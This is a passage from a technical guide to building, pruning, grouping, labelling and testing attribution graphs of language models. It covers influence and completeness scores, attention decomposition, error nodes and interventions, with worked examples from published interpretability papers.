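Along the three main paths of the acronym graph, attention heads carry information about "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the end of the prompt. There it activates features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. These feed "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the score for the output. Each word also has a direct arrow to the output, which represents the effect that attention heads carry without going through another feature.

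Two more groups of features explain why the model writes initials at all. One is active inside an acronym, and the other is active on an N at the start of an acronym. Both have positive arrows to "DAG".

The full graph is far too large to print. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the author has to decide which to remove.

### Influence along every path

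Ameisen and colleagues measure a node's importance by its influence, which counts all the paths from it to the output. The size of a node's direct arrow to the output is a poor guide to its importance because, for example, "Analytics" affects "DAG" largely through other features.

They first express every contribution as a share of its target's inputs, based on absolute values, as the model legend does for arrow thickness. The matrix A holds these shares. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, so A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix:

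B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum has an end, because information never flows back to an earlier layer and no path can go round in a circle.

Take a graph with one token, one error node, one feature and one output.

| Arrow | Contribution | Share of the target's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Token → feature | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error → feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Feature → output | 4 | 0.8 |
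| Token → output | 1 | 0.2 |

The feature's influence is 0.8. The token reaches the output directly and through the feature, so its influence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. The error node reaches the output only through the feature, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

These numbers add up to 1.8 because the path shared by the token and the feature counts toward both. Influence can rank nodes, but it doesn't divide the output among them. Only the nodes without inputs, here the token and the error node, have influences that add up to 1. If there are several output nodes, the calculation averages over them, weighted by their probabilities.

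Taking absolute values makes two large inputs that mostly cancel look like the main causes, much like the two position arrows into the line-break feature in the previous section. For example, a node with inputs of +5, −4 and +1 has a total input of 2, but the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative contributions to zero as an alternative, which would hide the inhibition altogether. The author should state in the caption which method they used.

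### Two scores for the missing parts

The **replacement score** is the share of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through an error node. In the small graph, the score is 0.8, which is the token's influence. The remaining 0.2 starts at the error node, so nobody can trace it back to the prompt.

The **completeness score** looks at one step at a time. As *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it, each node gets the fraction of its input that comes from nodes other than errors, and the score averages these fractions, weighted by the nodes' influence on the output. Here the fraction is 0.75 for the feature and 1 for the output. If the output has a weight of 1 and the average covers only nodes with inputs, the score is

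(0.8 × 0.75 + 1 × 1) / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.89

Completeness gives partial credit, so it is usually higher than the replacement score. In a chain where every node gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is. The replacement score falls from 0.9 after one step to 0.81 after two and 0.66 after four, because each step adds more unexplained influence.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. The score probably fell because separate transcoders produce longer paths, as the Copenhagen example showed.

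Neither score has a fixed pass mark. *Cross-Layer TopK* tested four ways of deciding which features are active, and the best reached a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, averaged over 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The two papers used different models and prompts, so the gap doesn't show that one transcoder is better.

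An author can also raise the scores by allowing more features to be active. One design in *Cross-Layer TopK* had the second-highest replacement score although its reconstructions were the worst of the four. It had 452 active features per token and the winner had 360, so influence had more routes around the error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every original neuron becomes a node. Nothing is missing, so the replacement score is 1.0, but the graph is as hard to read as the model. A replacement score therefore needs the number of active features per token printed next to it.

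### Choosing how much to prune

Pruning has two stages. The first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. The second scores each arrow between the remaining nodes by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, then keeps the top arrows until they account for 98% of the total score. These settings remove a larger share of the arrows than of the nodes, typically keeping about one arrow in 500.

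In the small graph, the token and the feature account for 1.6 of the total influence of 1.8, or 89%. A node threshold of 0.9 keeps both and removes the error node. Removing it makes the picture tidier but leaves the replacement score at 0.8, because removed nodes count as errors. If the author also removed the feature, only the direct arrow from token to output would remain, and the score would drop to 0.2.

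Ameisen and colleagues published the trade-off for another acronym, in which the model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 137 removes 99 nodes and loses 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 removes only 28 nodes but loses 0.12. There is no obvious place to stop, and Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their defaults by hand to keep the graphs manageable. Even 137 nodes is too many for a printed figure. An author who shows 27 can put the 137-node version in an appendix, so readers can check whether the smaller graph leaves out anything important.

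Most published diagrams are smaller still, because the author picks out the most interesting part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these selections, since they often omit features that are necessary but dull, such as "this is a math problem". Neuronpedia does score them, and according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's versions of the two scores credit only the features that the author has grouped. A completeness score of 0.8 may therefore apply to the author's selection on Neuronpedia but to the graph before pruning in a paper.

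### Why attention went where it did

The arrows are exact for the local replacement model, but they don't include a feature's effect on attention patterns, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. The graph therefore shows what each head moved between tokens but not why it attended to those tokens. In the acronym graph, this gap probably hides only the role of "National", but on other prompts it hides the whole explanation.

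Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has arrows from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model produced "Sally" because the word was already in the text. The graph omits the interesting step, which is how the model found that word among all the others. An induction head presumably found it, but researchers knew about induction heads long before attribution graphs existed.

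A multiple-choice question gives an even less informative graph. A user asks what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part for both prompts. They use the fact that a head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying the activations at one token with those at the other. If each set of activations is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

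score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ Mᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

Here qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the token that attends (the query side), kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the token that receives attention (the key side), and Mᵢⱼ is a number computed from the head's weights.

When the aunt's name is "Mary Sue" and the text ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". The main terms in a head's score for "Sue" could look like this, with invented numbers.

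| | "Sue": token after "Mary" | "Sue": name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| **Last token: "Mary"** | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| **Last token: name of an aunt or uncle** | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Nearly all of the score comes from the diagonal. The head attends to "Sue" for two reasons, a match on "Mary" and a match on aunts and uncles, and a diagram should list them separately. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in the real model, along with weaker terms such as a general tendency to attend to names.

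Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which attention heads were responsible for each arrow. This is impractical in a transcoder graph. If two features are ten layers apart and each layer has 16 heads, information can pass through any of the 16 heads or skip attention at each layer, which gives 17¹⁰ routes, or about 2 trillion. They instead trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew arrows only between neighbouring layers. No arrow can then involve a chain of heads, and its size splits into one part per head. But the arrows through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. An author has to choose between a graph with more reliable MLP steps and one that explains attention, and should name the kind in the caption.

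In the "Aunt Sally" case, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by attending to the title before it. In the multiple-choice case, heads attended to option B because features for a correct answer were active there. They attended more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

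Sometimes a model's answer depends entirely on which attention heads carry the information. Claude 3.5 Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong inputs from "banana", and the features on that word did not differ in a way that explained the result. But the inputs came through different heads. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does when it doesn't. A diagram without the heads would show a banana feature leading to each answer but not why the answers differ.

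A printed graph can show this information in an inset on the arrow. For the multiple-choice question, the inset could read "several heads; query: multiple-choice answer needed; key: correct answer".

The method still doesn't fully explain an attention pattern. A head's attention weights sum to one across tokens, as probabilities do across classes, so "Sally" can gain attention because another word lost it. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for all the other words but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. They also leave out the effect of word order. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) measures how much of a head's attention scores the known features leave unexplained, and a similar number would be useful in the inset.

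Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave GPT-2 extra training that removed most of its attention connections. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution score, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. The resulting graph is much easier to annotate, but it shows the retrained model rather than the original.

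### Features that matter by staying silent

In the first section's example, dog fur turned off the car neuron. An attribution graph contains only active units, so a graph for the photograph with the dog in the driver's seat would have no box for the car neuron. It couldn't show that the fur had prevented the network from detecting a car.

Ameisen and colleagues met the same problem when they studied why models make up facts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. This suppression lets the model answer a question about Michael Jordan, but nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features when the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person, so the model declines. The graph for Michael Jordan leaves out the "can't answer" features, so it omits part of the reason the model answered instead of declining.

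They found these features by comparing the two prompts and looking at everything active on at least one of them. An author can do the same with any suspected case and add the silent feature to the graph by hand. Its incoming arrows still add up to its input, which is now below the threshold, so the inhibition becomes visible. Its outgoing arrows are all zero, so its influence is also zero, and pruning would delete it unless the author exempts it. A hollow box labeled "silent here, active for Michael Batkin" would distinguish it from the active features and from the dashed boxes for errors.

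The comparison works only if the author already suspects what to compare. There is no established way to find the few features whose inactivity matters among millions of inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would switch on if a single active feature were removed.

### Error nodes that hide an origin

Error nodes cause the most trouble on unusual text, because transcoders are trained on ordinary text. In one case, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an Office macro that searches files for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. The graph shows active refusal features at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show how the model recognised the request.

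A score for the whole graph can conceal such a gap, because the average may still look good when errors dominate only at the token that matters. Kamath and colleagues found this problem with the World War II question. They traced the answer to the "correct answer" features on 1945, which seemed to depend on features for the end of the war. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, which most readers would want to know about.

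If a figure leaves out error nodes, a path that starts at one will look as if it starts at a feature. The figure should show the error node as a dashed box feeding into that feature, and give the error's share of the feature's input as a number.

Error nodes also account for part of the model's computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier kind of circuit made of sparse autoencoder features, in which removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The features that researchers could interpret depended on these uninterpretable nodes.

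### How much a small graph can reproduce

A completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. A score of 0.70 is easy to misread as "these 55 nodes produce 70% of the behaviour". Finding out what the nodes can do alone requires running the model with everything else switched off.

Chen, He and Mesgarani did this in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) with cross-layer transcoder features. They used sentences that mention two people and repeat one name, where the model should continue with the other. They measured how far the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, on a scale where 0 is the result for a corrupted prompt and 1 is the full model's result. Their best method for choosing features gave these results.

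| Feature nodes kept per prompt | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Fifty nodes, about as many as in a default pruned graph, recovered around a third of the preference. The results for Gemma also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.40 at 50 nodes, so the average is a poor guide to any one graph.

Part of the shortfall comes from features that matter only together. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and two inputs of 1.5. Neither input activates it alone, but both together do. A method that tests features one at a time would rank both inputs low. When Chen and colleagues gave extra credit to features that work well in combination, the gains were largest in the smallest graphs.

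Transcoder errors can't be the only reason small graphs fall short, because graphs of a model's own parts also have to be large. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The arrows in its graphs stand for what each attention head moves between two tokens, what each MLP adds, and what the residual stream carries forward. The researchers kept the largest contributions, set the rest to zero and compared the output with the original.

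About 0.1% of the arrows were enough to recover the most likely token. With 1%, the graph reproduced 40% to 60% of the probability the model spreads over possible next tokens, and reproducing more took many times more arrows. For a 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads, the full graph has about 5 million arrows, so 0.1% is about 5,000 and 1% is about 50,000.

These probably overestimate what is necessary. Kervadec and colleagues ranked the arrows by size alone, and a better method might find smaller graphs. Setting arrows to zero can also push the model into states it never reaches in normal use. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found with a similar test that keeping more of a pruned graph sometimes preserved the output less well, which the paper attributes to the test rather than the model.

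Even so, two of the findings should affect how an author chooses prompts. Kervadec and colleagues needed larger graphs when the model was uncertain and when the next word was rare. A small graph for a confident prediction of a common word is therefore weak evidence that the model's computations are simple in general. The smallest graphs also overlapped heavily between unrelated sentences. In one model, a fifth of the components accounted for 80% of the arrows across all inputs. Some components in a graph may therefore be active on every prompt, and a second graph for an unrelated prompt would help to identify them.

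### What to print beside the graph

The model legend earlier in this report explains what each mark means. An attribution graph also needs a note on how the author made it and how much is missing.

| State | Reason |
|---|---|
| The model, the transcoder, the full prompt, and the target token with its probability | The graph holds only for this combination |
| Whether the replacement model gives the same token without the corrections | With the corrections, it always does |
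| Both pruning thresholds, any cap on the number of features, and the number of nodes before and after | Settings vary even within one tool: Hanna and colleagues' published example keeps 95% of arrow influence, and the command-line default is 98% |
| Replacement and completeness scores for the graph as drawn, with the number of active features per token | Scores from before pruning are higher, and more features raise both |
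| The largest error node and what it feeds | An average can hide a gap at the one step that matters |
| "Attention patterns fixed", or the heads and feature pairs behind the main arrows | Readers will otherwise take a missing arrow to mean no effect |
| Any silent features added by hand, and the comparison prompt that revealed them | Silent features are absent by default |

General warnings are easy to skip, so the note should name the places in the figure where they apply. For the acronym graph, the note could read, "'National' has almost no influence here, but it may affect which words the model attends to, which this graph cannot show."

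## Grouping, labelling and simplifying a diagram

A pruned attribution graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, while the schematic that most readers see has about ten boxes. To make the schematic, the author merges features that play a similar role on the prompt into supernodes, names them, and removes most of what is left. Doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph, and there is no single correct result.

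### When features can share a box

Three features in the acronym graph from the previous section are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only the word's initial D matters for the acronym. All three also have positive arrows to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues drew them as one box.

Depending on the claim, they group features that fire in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar arrows. But they generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign.

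The sign matters because the arrow from a box is the sum of its members' arrows. Suppose the three "Digital" features contribute 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 to "say D_", so the box's arrow is 5.0. If the author adds a fourth feature that contributes −4.0, the arrow shrinks to 1.0, and "Digital" seems to hardly matter. The fourth feature should have its own box with an inhibitory arrow. (These numbers are invented.)

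If the members of a box promote one another, the box behaves roughly like a single unit, because strengthening one member strengthens the others. If one member inhibits another, it is unclear what an "active" box would mean, and readers can't see the inhibition because the box hides arrows between its members.

An author also shouldn't calculate a box's influence by adding up its members' influences, because a path through two members would count twice.

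### What a supernode hides

A grouping that works on one prompt may fail on another. If a prompt asked the model to copy "DIGITAL" exactly, the difference between upper and lower case would matter, and merging the upper- and lower-case features into one box would hide the step that explains the answer. Authors should therefore regroup the features for each new prompt, even if its wording is nearly the same.

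Supernodes can also contain polysemantic features. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one box combines features for the name "Michael", the full name, other celebrities, and Michael Jordan together with unrelated concepts. One of these features fires more strongly on "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Including it is reasonable if it contributes to the answer, but the label "Michael Jordan" describes its role on this prompt, not its usual meaning. An asterisk in the list of members could mark such features.

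Ameisen and colleagues did not score how much their final schematics explain. They also did not measure how coherent their groups are, and left readers to judge that. One of their ideas for future work is to compare related prompts and leave out the features that appear on all of them. For the acronym, an author could draw graphs for several other invented organisations. Features that are active every time probably help the model write acronyms in general, while the rest explain why it wrote "DAG". Removing the general features makes the figure easier to read, but they may still be necessary for the model's output.

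Neuronpedia's scores count only grouped features, so they partly measure what a schematic omits. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an early account of an automatic grouping method, reports an average replacement score over five prompts of 0.70 for the pruned graphs and 0.54 for the grouped features alone. Completeness fell from 0.90 to 0.83. Hand-made figures can omit much more. A published schematic for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has a replacement score of 0.30, so 70% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through something outside its boxes.

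### Naming a box

A box's label should describe what its members have in common, which is hard to do when the author already knows the answer. On the Dallas prompt, one active feature responds to "capital" in texts about finance. Labelling it "capital city" would make the diagram neater but misrepresent the feature. A more accurate label is "the word 'capital', several senses".

It helps to name a group without looking at the prompt. The author can show a colleague the members' example panels in random order, ask for a name, and compare it with the label in the figure. If the colleague suggests "finance" and the label in the figure is "capital city", that label came from the prompt.

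Features that represent a concept should be in a separate box from features that promote saying it. "Texas" features respond to mentions of the state, while "say Texas" features make the model more likely to write its name. If one box contained both, readers couldn't tell whether the model was representing Texas or about to write the name. Features that suppress the name need a third box because they have the opposite effect on the output.

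### Grouping by effects on the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, by the vectors the features write and by their arrows in the diagram, but no method covered all the kinds of group they needed. Three later approaches use other information.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grouped the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by what they do on the prompts under study. It calculated how much each word of the prompt contributed to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens. Two neurons belong in the same group if they are similar on both sets of numbers.

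They combined the two similarities with a harmonic mean, after setting negative values to zero:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If they push the output in opposite directions, their combined similarity is 0. This keeps neurons apart when they respond to the same words but have different effects.

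On questions about state capitals, the method sorted neurons into 64 groups, and almost no pair within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output. With k-means, a standard clustering method, 10.3% of pairs did. The method's groups were not clearly separated, though. Their silhouette score was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more distinct groups. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups by hand, so the method doesn't determine how many boxes a figure needs.

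To make the Dallas graph readable, Arora and colleagues drew only the 50 strongest arrows between groups and omitted any group that had none of them. This rule is easy to state in a caption, but it can remove a group that acts through many weak arrows. They printed the complete graph in an appendix, where readers can look for such groups.

### Grouping by descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, for every step of labelling and grouping features. The model described each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then formed groups from the 50 most influential features, assigned the remaining features in batches of 50, and merged, renamed or removed groups. This cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585.

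They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. A judge model was given a description of each group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group, and then which five of ten texts activate a member of it.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph | Correct features (chance 10%) | Correct texts (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
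| By people | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| By GPT-5 mini, from the top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups did at least as well as the human ones, but the first test may be unfair to people. Its nine wrong choices came from ungrouped features in the same graph. A person who groups only the best examples of "Texas" leaves other Texas features ungrouped, and these make the right answer harder to pick out.

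A separate experiment used 100 questions such as the one about Dallas, where the model has to work out the state or country before naming the capital. In 97 of them, the pipeline produced a group for this intermediate step. In two it missed features that were present, and in one the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

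The method did much worse on arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 additions, and only 12 of the 1,885 resulting groups had names that described a step in the calculation. Most of the others had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens". A diagram with these boxes would miss steps like the "6 + 9" feature, which the operand plots revealed. Yet when the team scored 20 of these graphs, the judge picked the right feature 87% of the time and the right texts 70% of the time. The scores measure whether the contents of each box belong together, so they can be high even when the boxes don't explain the computation.

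The pipeline doesn't use the features' layers, their token positions or the arrows between them. GPT-5 mini also received the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, and was told to leave out groups that seemed unconnected to the rest. Leaving groups out makes the figures tidy, but it could remove an unexpected mechanism.

Grouping doesn't remove all surprises. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had another language model narrow them down to ten, and found two of these interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Several feature groups in its graph concerned rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water, and further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River". An author looking for surprises should still go through the ungrouped features by hand.

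### Grouping by responses to new prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested each feature on four or five new prompts that keep the original's sentence structure but change its content. One feature in Gemma 2 2B peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which suggests that it detects the word itself. On the new prompts it also peaks on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the method labels it "say capital".

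Fixed thresholds assign each feature one of four roles. A feature can detect one word, respond to a few related words, respond weakly across a phrase, or promote a word that comes next. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone who disagrees with a grouping can look up which threshold caused it, whereas it is difficult to trace the cause when a language model judges the grouping. The researchers set the thresholds by hand on a few pilot graphs and did not test how much the groups depend on them.

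For the Dallas prompt, the automatic method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, whereas the hand-made schematic has 21 features in five groups. The automatic version scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the schematic. The higher scores aren't evidence of better grouping because, as *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* points out, they depend on the choice of features and hardly at all on the grouping.

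Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. For example, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota to see whether the model would name Minnesota's capital. The preprint reports 44,596 such interventions, and the conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596.

| Subject | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
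|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels capture something that influence alone doesn't. But a pair counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked, and the researchers searched for the best strength when the default failed, so the percentages measure how well the groups work under favourable settings. When the target was Dallas, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the hand-made ones for 38. A small schematic can apparently contain most of the features needed for this change, even if its replacement score is low.

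All four subjects involve two-step factual questions in English. In the earlier account, the method found no valid groups for a French sentence when the test prompts were in English. Adding French prompts and function words, along with some corrections by hand, improved the results.

For a new figure, it is reasonable to let a language model suggest groups, then test the important groups on new prompts and separate any members that have opposite effects. For arithmetic and other tasks with a systematic set of inputs, the researcher still needs to make something like an operand plot before naming the boxes.

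### Interactive figures

An interactive figure can open with the ten-box schematic and show details on demand. In the web version of Ameisen and colleagues' paper, hovering over a box shows the example panels of its members. Readers can also open the full graph, click through its nodes and make their own groups. *CLT-Forge* offers a similar interface in which users can also draw arrows between groups and intervene on a whole group at once.

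Links from each box to its members matter most, because they let readers check the author's labels. Adjustable thresholds are also useful. Before relying on the main path, readers can check whether it disappears when the cutoff moves slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.06.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, whose graphs have a slider for the arrow threshold and controls for pruned nodes. The nodes are attention heads, MLPs or neurons instead of dictionary features. The tool can also show two circuits side by side, from different random seeds, discovery methods or tasks. One of its measures of agreement divides the number of nodes in both circuits by the number in either. If two circuits of 10 nodes each share 6, they have 14 different nodes, and the overlap is 6/14, or 43%.

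A comparison of supernodes should cover their members as well as their labels, because two diagrams can both have a "Texas" box without sharing any features. If the features come from different dictionaries, their numbers don't correspond, so the author has to compare the texts that activate them.

A static figure has to answer in print the questions that readers could otherwise answer for themselves.

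| Reader's question | Interactive figure | Static figure |
|---|---|---|
| What is in this box? | Click to see the members and their examples | Number of members in the corner, full list in an appendix |
| How strong is this arrow? | Hover to see the value | Value printed on the main arrows |
| What did the author remove? | Switch to the full graph | Number of nodes removed, with the most influential one named |
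| Does the result depend on the cutoff? | Move the slider | Cutoff, and what changes at a stricter and a looser one |
| Would another run give the same circuit? | Open both side by side | Overlap, and any boxes that appear in only one |

Static figures still have advantages over interactive ones, because every reader sees the same picture and it will work in ten years, when a website may not. Many readers of an interactive figure never change the opening view, so that view needs as careful a caption as a printed figure.

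It is best to provide both a static summary and an interactive version of a circuit diagram. The static diagrams in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) summarize larger graphs, and Claude helped select the most important paths. The supplement contains interactive versions so readers can check the selection. When a language model helps simplify a figure, this should be noted in the caption, because a plausible summary can still omit an important path.

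User studies of these tools need to measure more than satisfaction. *NeuroViz* (2026) compared a tool for visualising network training against six other tools, and measured usability, perceived workload and perceived trust. But people can trust a circuit diagram and still misread it. A better test would ask them to predict how switching off one of the boxes affects the output, and compare their predictions with the model's behaviour.

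### From 133 nodes to 15

The following table lists every simplification in a schematic of the acronym graph. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the graph | Before | After | What the author did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a clear role | 64 | 10 boxes | Merged features with the same role on this prompt; 3 are polysemantic |
| General features | 30 | 0 | Removed features that were also active for four other acronyms |
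| Features without a clear label | 18 | 0 | Removed them, including the 14th most influential node |
| Words of the prompt | 8 | 3 | Kept "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" |
| Error nodes | 12 | 1 | Kept the largest as a dashed box |
| Output | 1 | 1 | Traced only "DAG" |
| Arrows within a box | 85 | 0 | Hid them |
| Arrows between the remaining parts | 410 | 18 | Added them up into 40 arrows, then removed 22 with a share below 0.05 |
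| Arrows to or from removed nodes | 900 | 0 | Removed them |
| Height | Layer of each feature | Average layer of each box | Hid the spread, which is up to 6 layers |
| Completeness and replacement scores | 0.81 and 0.58 | 0.66 and 0.31 | Counted everything removed as an error |

The table can go in an appendix, with the main points in the caption:

> We simplified this diagram from a pruned graph of 133 nodes. The ten solid boxes contain 64 features, and the number in each box's corner is its feature count. We grouped features by hand according to their role on this prompt, and three of them also respond to unrelated words. We removed 30 features that were also active for other acronyms, 18 that we could not label, 11 error nodes and five words, including "National", which may affect what the model attends to. Each arrow is a sum over the features in a box, and we left out shares below 0.05.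 Simplifying the graph lowered the replacement score from 0.58 to 0.31. The supplement contains the full graph and the members of every box.

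## Testing a diagram against the model

A careful caption lists what the author merged and removed, but it doesn't show whether the model works the way the diagram implies. The arrows in an attribution graph are exact only for a substitute model. To test whether they hold for the original, researchers change something inside the original model (an intervention) and compare the result with what the diagram predicts.

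### A diagram as a list of claims

Each box in a diagram is a claim that some part of the model matters to the output, and each arrow is a claim about how it matters. A missing arrow between two boxes is also a claim, since readers will assume there is no important effect between those parts.

Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. Their diagram of this prediction has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and goes through features for basketball, which raise the score for "basketball" and lower the one for "football".

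| Part of the diagram | Claim | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" box | The name matters to the answer | Suppress the box | Large effect on the score for "basketball" |
| "Sport" box | The request for a sport matters | Suppress the box | Large effect on the score |
| "Basketball discussion" box | It is a step on the way to the answer | Suppress the box | Large effect on the score |
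| No arrow between "Michael Jordan" and "sport" | The two paths run in parallel | Suppress one box and measure the other | Comparatively small effect |

The first three results would also fit a chain in which the "sport" features activate the "Michael Jordan" features. The fourth result counts against a chain, because suppressing the "sport" features would then have turned off the "Michael Jordan" features. Still, there was a small effect, so a caption should call the paths "mostly separate".

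The negative arrow to "football" needs its own test. An author could suppress the basketball features and check whether the "football" score rises. The probability of "football" would be a misleading measure, as in the earlier example of the cat and dog classes.

### How to suppress a box

Ameisen and colleagues suppress features in three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
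2. Choose a range of layers and a factor. A factor of −1 turns an activation of 4 into −4. Recalculate the MLP outputs in that range with the changed activation.
3. Run the model again with the attention patterns and the recalculated outputs held fixed, and let the later layers respond.

Holding the outputs fixed prevents double counting. If the researchers added a feature's vector at layers 2 and 3 without doing so, the change at layer 2 might already have altered what layer 3 computes.

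Ameisen and colleagues themselves point out a limitation of this method. Suppose a diagram has a path from A to B to C to the output. Suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the arrow from A to B comes from the same fixed weights that carry the effect in the test. Only the later effects on C and the output can prove the diagram wrong, so a figure whose main evidence is that suppressing A reduced B is a very weak test of the diagram.

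Fixed attention patterns limit the test further. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for "National" with attention fixed can't show whether the word affects the output by changing the attention patterns. To find out, the author would have to repeat the test and let the model recompute its attention.

The effect of an intervention also depends on its strength. Suppressing the "say _A" box in the acronym diagram at a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on "DAG", but the effect was visible at −5. The "say _A" box contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and it influences the output indirectly. A weak result at one strength is poor evidence that a box doesn't matter. But a very large factor can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, where many interventions would change the answer. Applying the same factor to an unrelated box with a similar number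 of features and similar activations provides a fair comparison.

The biggest weakness in these case studies is the choice of layers. Ameisen and colleagues tried several layer ranges for each box and used the one with the largest effect on the output. If five ranges reduced a score by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 (invented numbers), the figure would show 0.9, although the median was 0.2.

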